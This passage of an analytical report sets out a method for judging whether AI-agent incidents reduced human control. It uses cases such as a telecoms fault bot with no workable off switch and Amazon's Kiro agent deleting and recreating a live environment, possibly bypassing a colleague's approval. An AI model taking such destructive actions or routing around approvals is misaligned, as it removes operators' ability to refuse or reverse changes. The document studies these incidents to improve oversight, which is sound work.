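Wang and colleagues write that the bot carried on despite staff attempts to stop it, but the original report describes no particular attempt. According to that report, the company could only run every fault through the bot or none of them. Turning the bot off would have meant handling all the faults by hand, and the company had already let go of the staff who could have done that.

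Whether the company lost control here depends on the baseline. Each mistaken dispatch wasted money but left the company with the same unusable off switch it had the day before, so no single dispatch reduced its control. But the company had much less control than in the month before the launch, when it could give any fault to a person. Now it could stop the bot only by leaving customers' faults unattended. A reviewer should report both comparisons.

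The company's own decisions caused the larger loss. In the aviation system's terms, the unsafe act was the mistaken dispatch, but the company had also placed the bot between customers and staff, launched it without a fallback and cut jobs to save money. The company chose to give up those staff, but it seems not to have realised that it was also giving up its only practical way to stop the bot.

The writer puts the operating cost at about $11 million and says that a project to repair the bot lasted more than a year. The bot did not evidently overreach, since it was allowed to send technicians. The case therefore shows a serious loss of control without any disobedience. In the egg purchase, the agent clearly overreached, but the loss of control lasted minutes. It is unknown whether customers could get past the bot to a person.

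### Kiro and the missing second approval

In December 2025, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

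Amazon blames the outage on "user error", not AI. It says the cause was a misconfigured role, which gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It calls the event extremely limited and says no customers contacted it about the interruption.

The person whose control matters most is the colleague who would normally have had to approve the change. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed this approval using the engineer's access. The Decoder instead reports that the engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, and that Kiro had the same permissions as they did.

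If the approval rule still applied and Kiro bypassed it, the agent took away the colleague's chance to refuse. But if the misconfigured role had already lifted the rule, the permissions had removed that chance before Kiro started. Amazon's and The Decoder's accounts both point to the permissions, but only a dated copy of the settings would show whether the rule still applied when Kiro acted.

Either way, a second person could normally have refused the change, but this time could not. Amazon's explanation is about who was to blame, so it could be entirely right even if someone lost some control. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so a second person can again refuse a change.

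The engineer's position is less clear. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but users can configure which actions it may take. If the engineer turned the prompts off, they chose to give up that check. If the prompts were on and Kiro acted without authorisation, the engineer lost a means of intervening. Kiro's settings and a log of its prompts would show which happened.

Amazon was able to restore the service, while its customers could only wait. The lack of customer inquiries is evidence that the outage caused little displeasure, but it doesn't show what customers could have done.

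It is also unknown whether Kiro overreached. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), a machine-written entry, calls the changes "unauthorized", but the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes. The engineers may have approved a repair without expecting a deletion. A reviewer would need to see their instructions to tell whether Kiro exceeded them.

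### How to test the procedure

Researchers could test the procedure by giving the same incident files to several coders who can't see one another's answers. They could also vary the harm and anger described in each file to find out whether these influence the answers about control. Each coder should see only one version of an incident, since anyone who had read a version describing anger would remember it.

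For some files, the researchers would withhold the outcome at first. Coders would use the settings, backup records and stop attempts to judge what people could do. They would then learn how much damage followed and could revise their answers. The researchers would keep both the original and revised answers.

Some revisions to the control fields would be legitimate. For example, learning that Railway had a copy of PocketOS's database is new evidence about whether anyone could restore it. But the fields should stay the same if a reviewer learns only that an outage cost a customer $50,000, because that isn't evidence about what anyone could do.

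In other files, the researchers would rewrite the complaint in neutral language without losing any facts. "STOP, you useless thing!!!" would become "The operator sent a stop message at 14:06". The rewrite keeps the stop message because it is evidence of an attempt to intervene as well as of anger. This should change the displeasure field but not the control fields.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that coders find a reduction of control in 40% of the original files and 28% of the neutral ones. With several hundred files of each kind, the difference would probably not be due to chance, and the researchers could conclude that tone was influencing the coders.

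The researchers should report agreement for each field, since an average can hide a field with low agreement. Bouke's coders agreed in 86% of cases on whether several agents had coordinated, far more often than they agreed on whether the task was possible. The researchers should also report the share of "unknown" answers. If two coders agree on 90 of 100 files but both answer "unknown" for 80 of them, they agree on only 10 of the other 20.

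Researchers have already tried parts of this test. Wang and colleagues' two coders independently labelled some of the same incidents. They also each judged whether to include 50 candidates, and their agreement on inclusion had a kappa of 0.85. Bouke's second coder worked without seeing the first coder's answers. Neither study describes withholding outcomes or rewording complaints. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their model to score an agent's behaviour and not people's reactions to it, but a comparison with neutral wording would show whether the model did so.

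Coding everything twice doesn't remove every error. Bouke's study included a third pass over 550 answers about agent-safety tests, and 57 of the final answers, about one in ten, matched neither earlier pass. When coders disagree, someone should return to the original evidence rather than choose between their answers.

### Reviewing small incidents cheaply

A full review might take days, which is too long to spend on a misplaced button, so a company can begin with three questions. Did the agent change or delete a backup, safeguard, permission or record? Did anyone try to stop it and fail? Did the effects reach anyone outside the company? If every answer is "no", the reviewer can log the incident and end the review there. Any "yes" or "unknown" leads to a closer look. This check would flag the small firm's shortened backups but not the museum's American spelling.

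Operators can also list the stop commands, backups and people with authority for each agent in advance, much as Han and Boyle propose with their revocability record. After an incident, the reviewer would then need to check only what had changed.

The company can find out what the short check misses by fully reviewing a random sample of the incidents it closed. Suppose it closes 400 in a year, reviews 40 of them and finds that people lost control in two. This suggests about 20 such cases among the 400, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to more than 60. The company should also sample unreported changes to backups and permissions.

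### Operators who define a loss away

The procedure depends on a list of the operator's powers, and the operator will often write that list. A museum that has lost its only backup could claim that it never relied on backups. The telecoms company could truthfully report that its bot had an off switch. Operators may also exaggerate a loss, for example to get a refund from a supplier.

Accounts of an incident can change while a company is still discussing it. Fortune (2026) describes a Financial Times report on separate outages that affected Amazon's shopping site. An internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, so it doesn't show that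 Amazon hid a loss of control. But a reviewer who had only the final document wouldn't have known to ask why the reference was deleted.

The best protection is a list of the operator's powers over the agent, which the operator writes and dates before any incident. Reviewers should compare the list with the actual settings and backup records, and keep every draft of the incident report. If the list includes the consequences of using each power, the telecoms company's off switch would appear as "stops all automatic fault handling", which is much harder to mistake for a working control.

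Reviewers should also ask affected people what they could do about the incident, because the operator may not know that nobody answers its complaints line. For serious incidents, someone outside the company should check the attribution. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings, and outsiders can't check an analysis the company doesn't share. An operator could still falsify its records, but that is harder and riskier than choosing a convenient description after the event.
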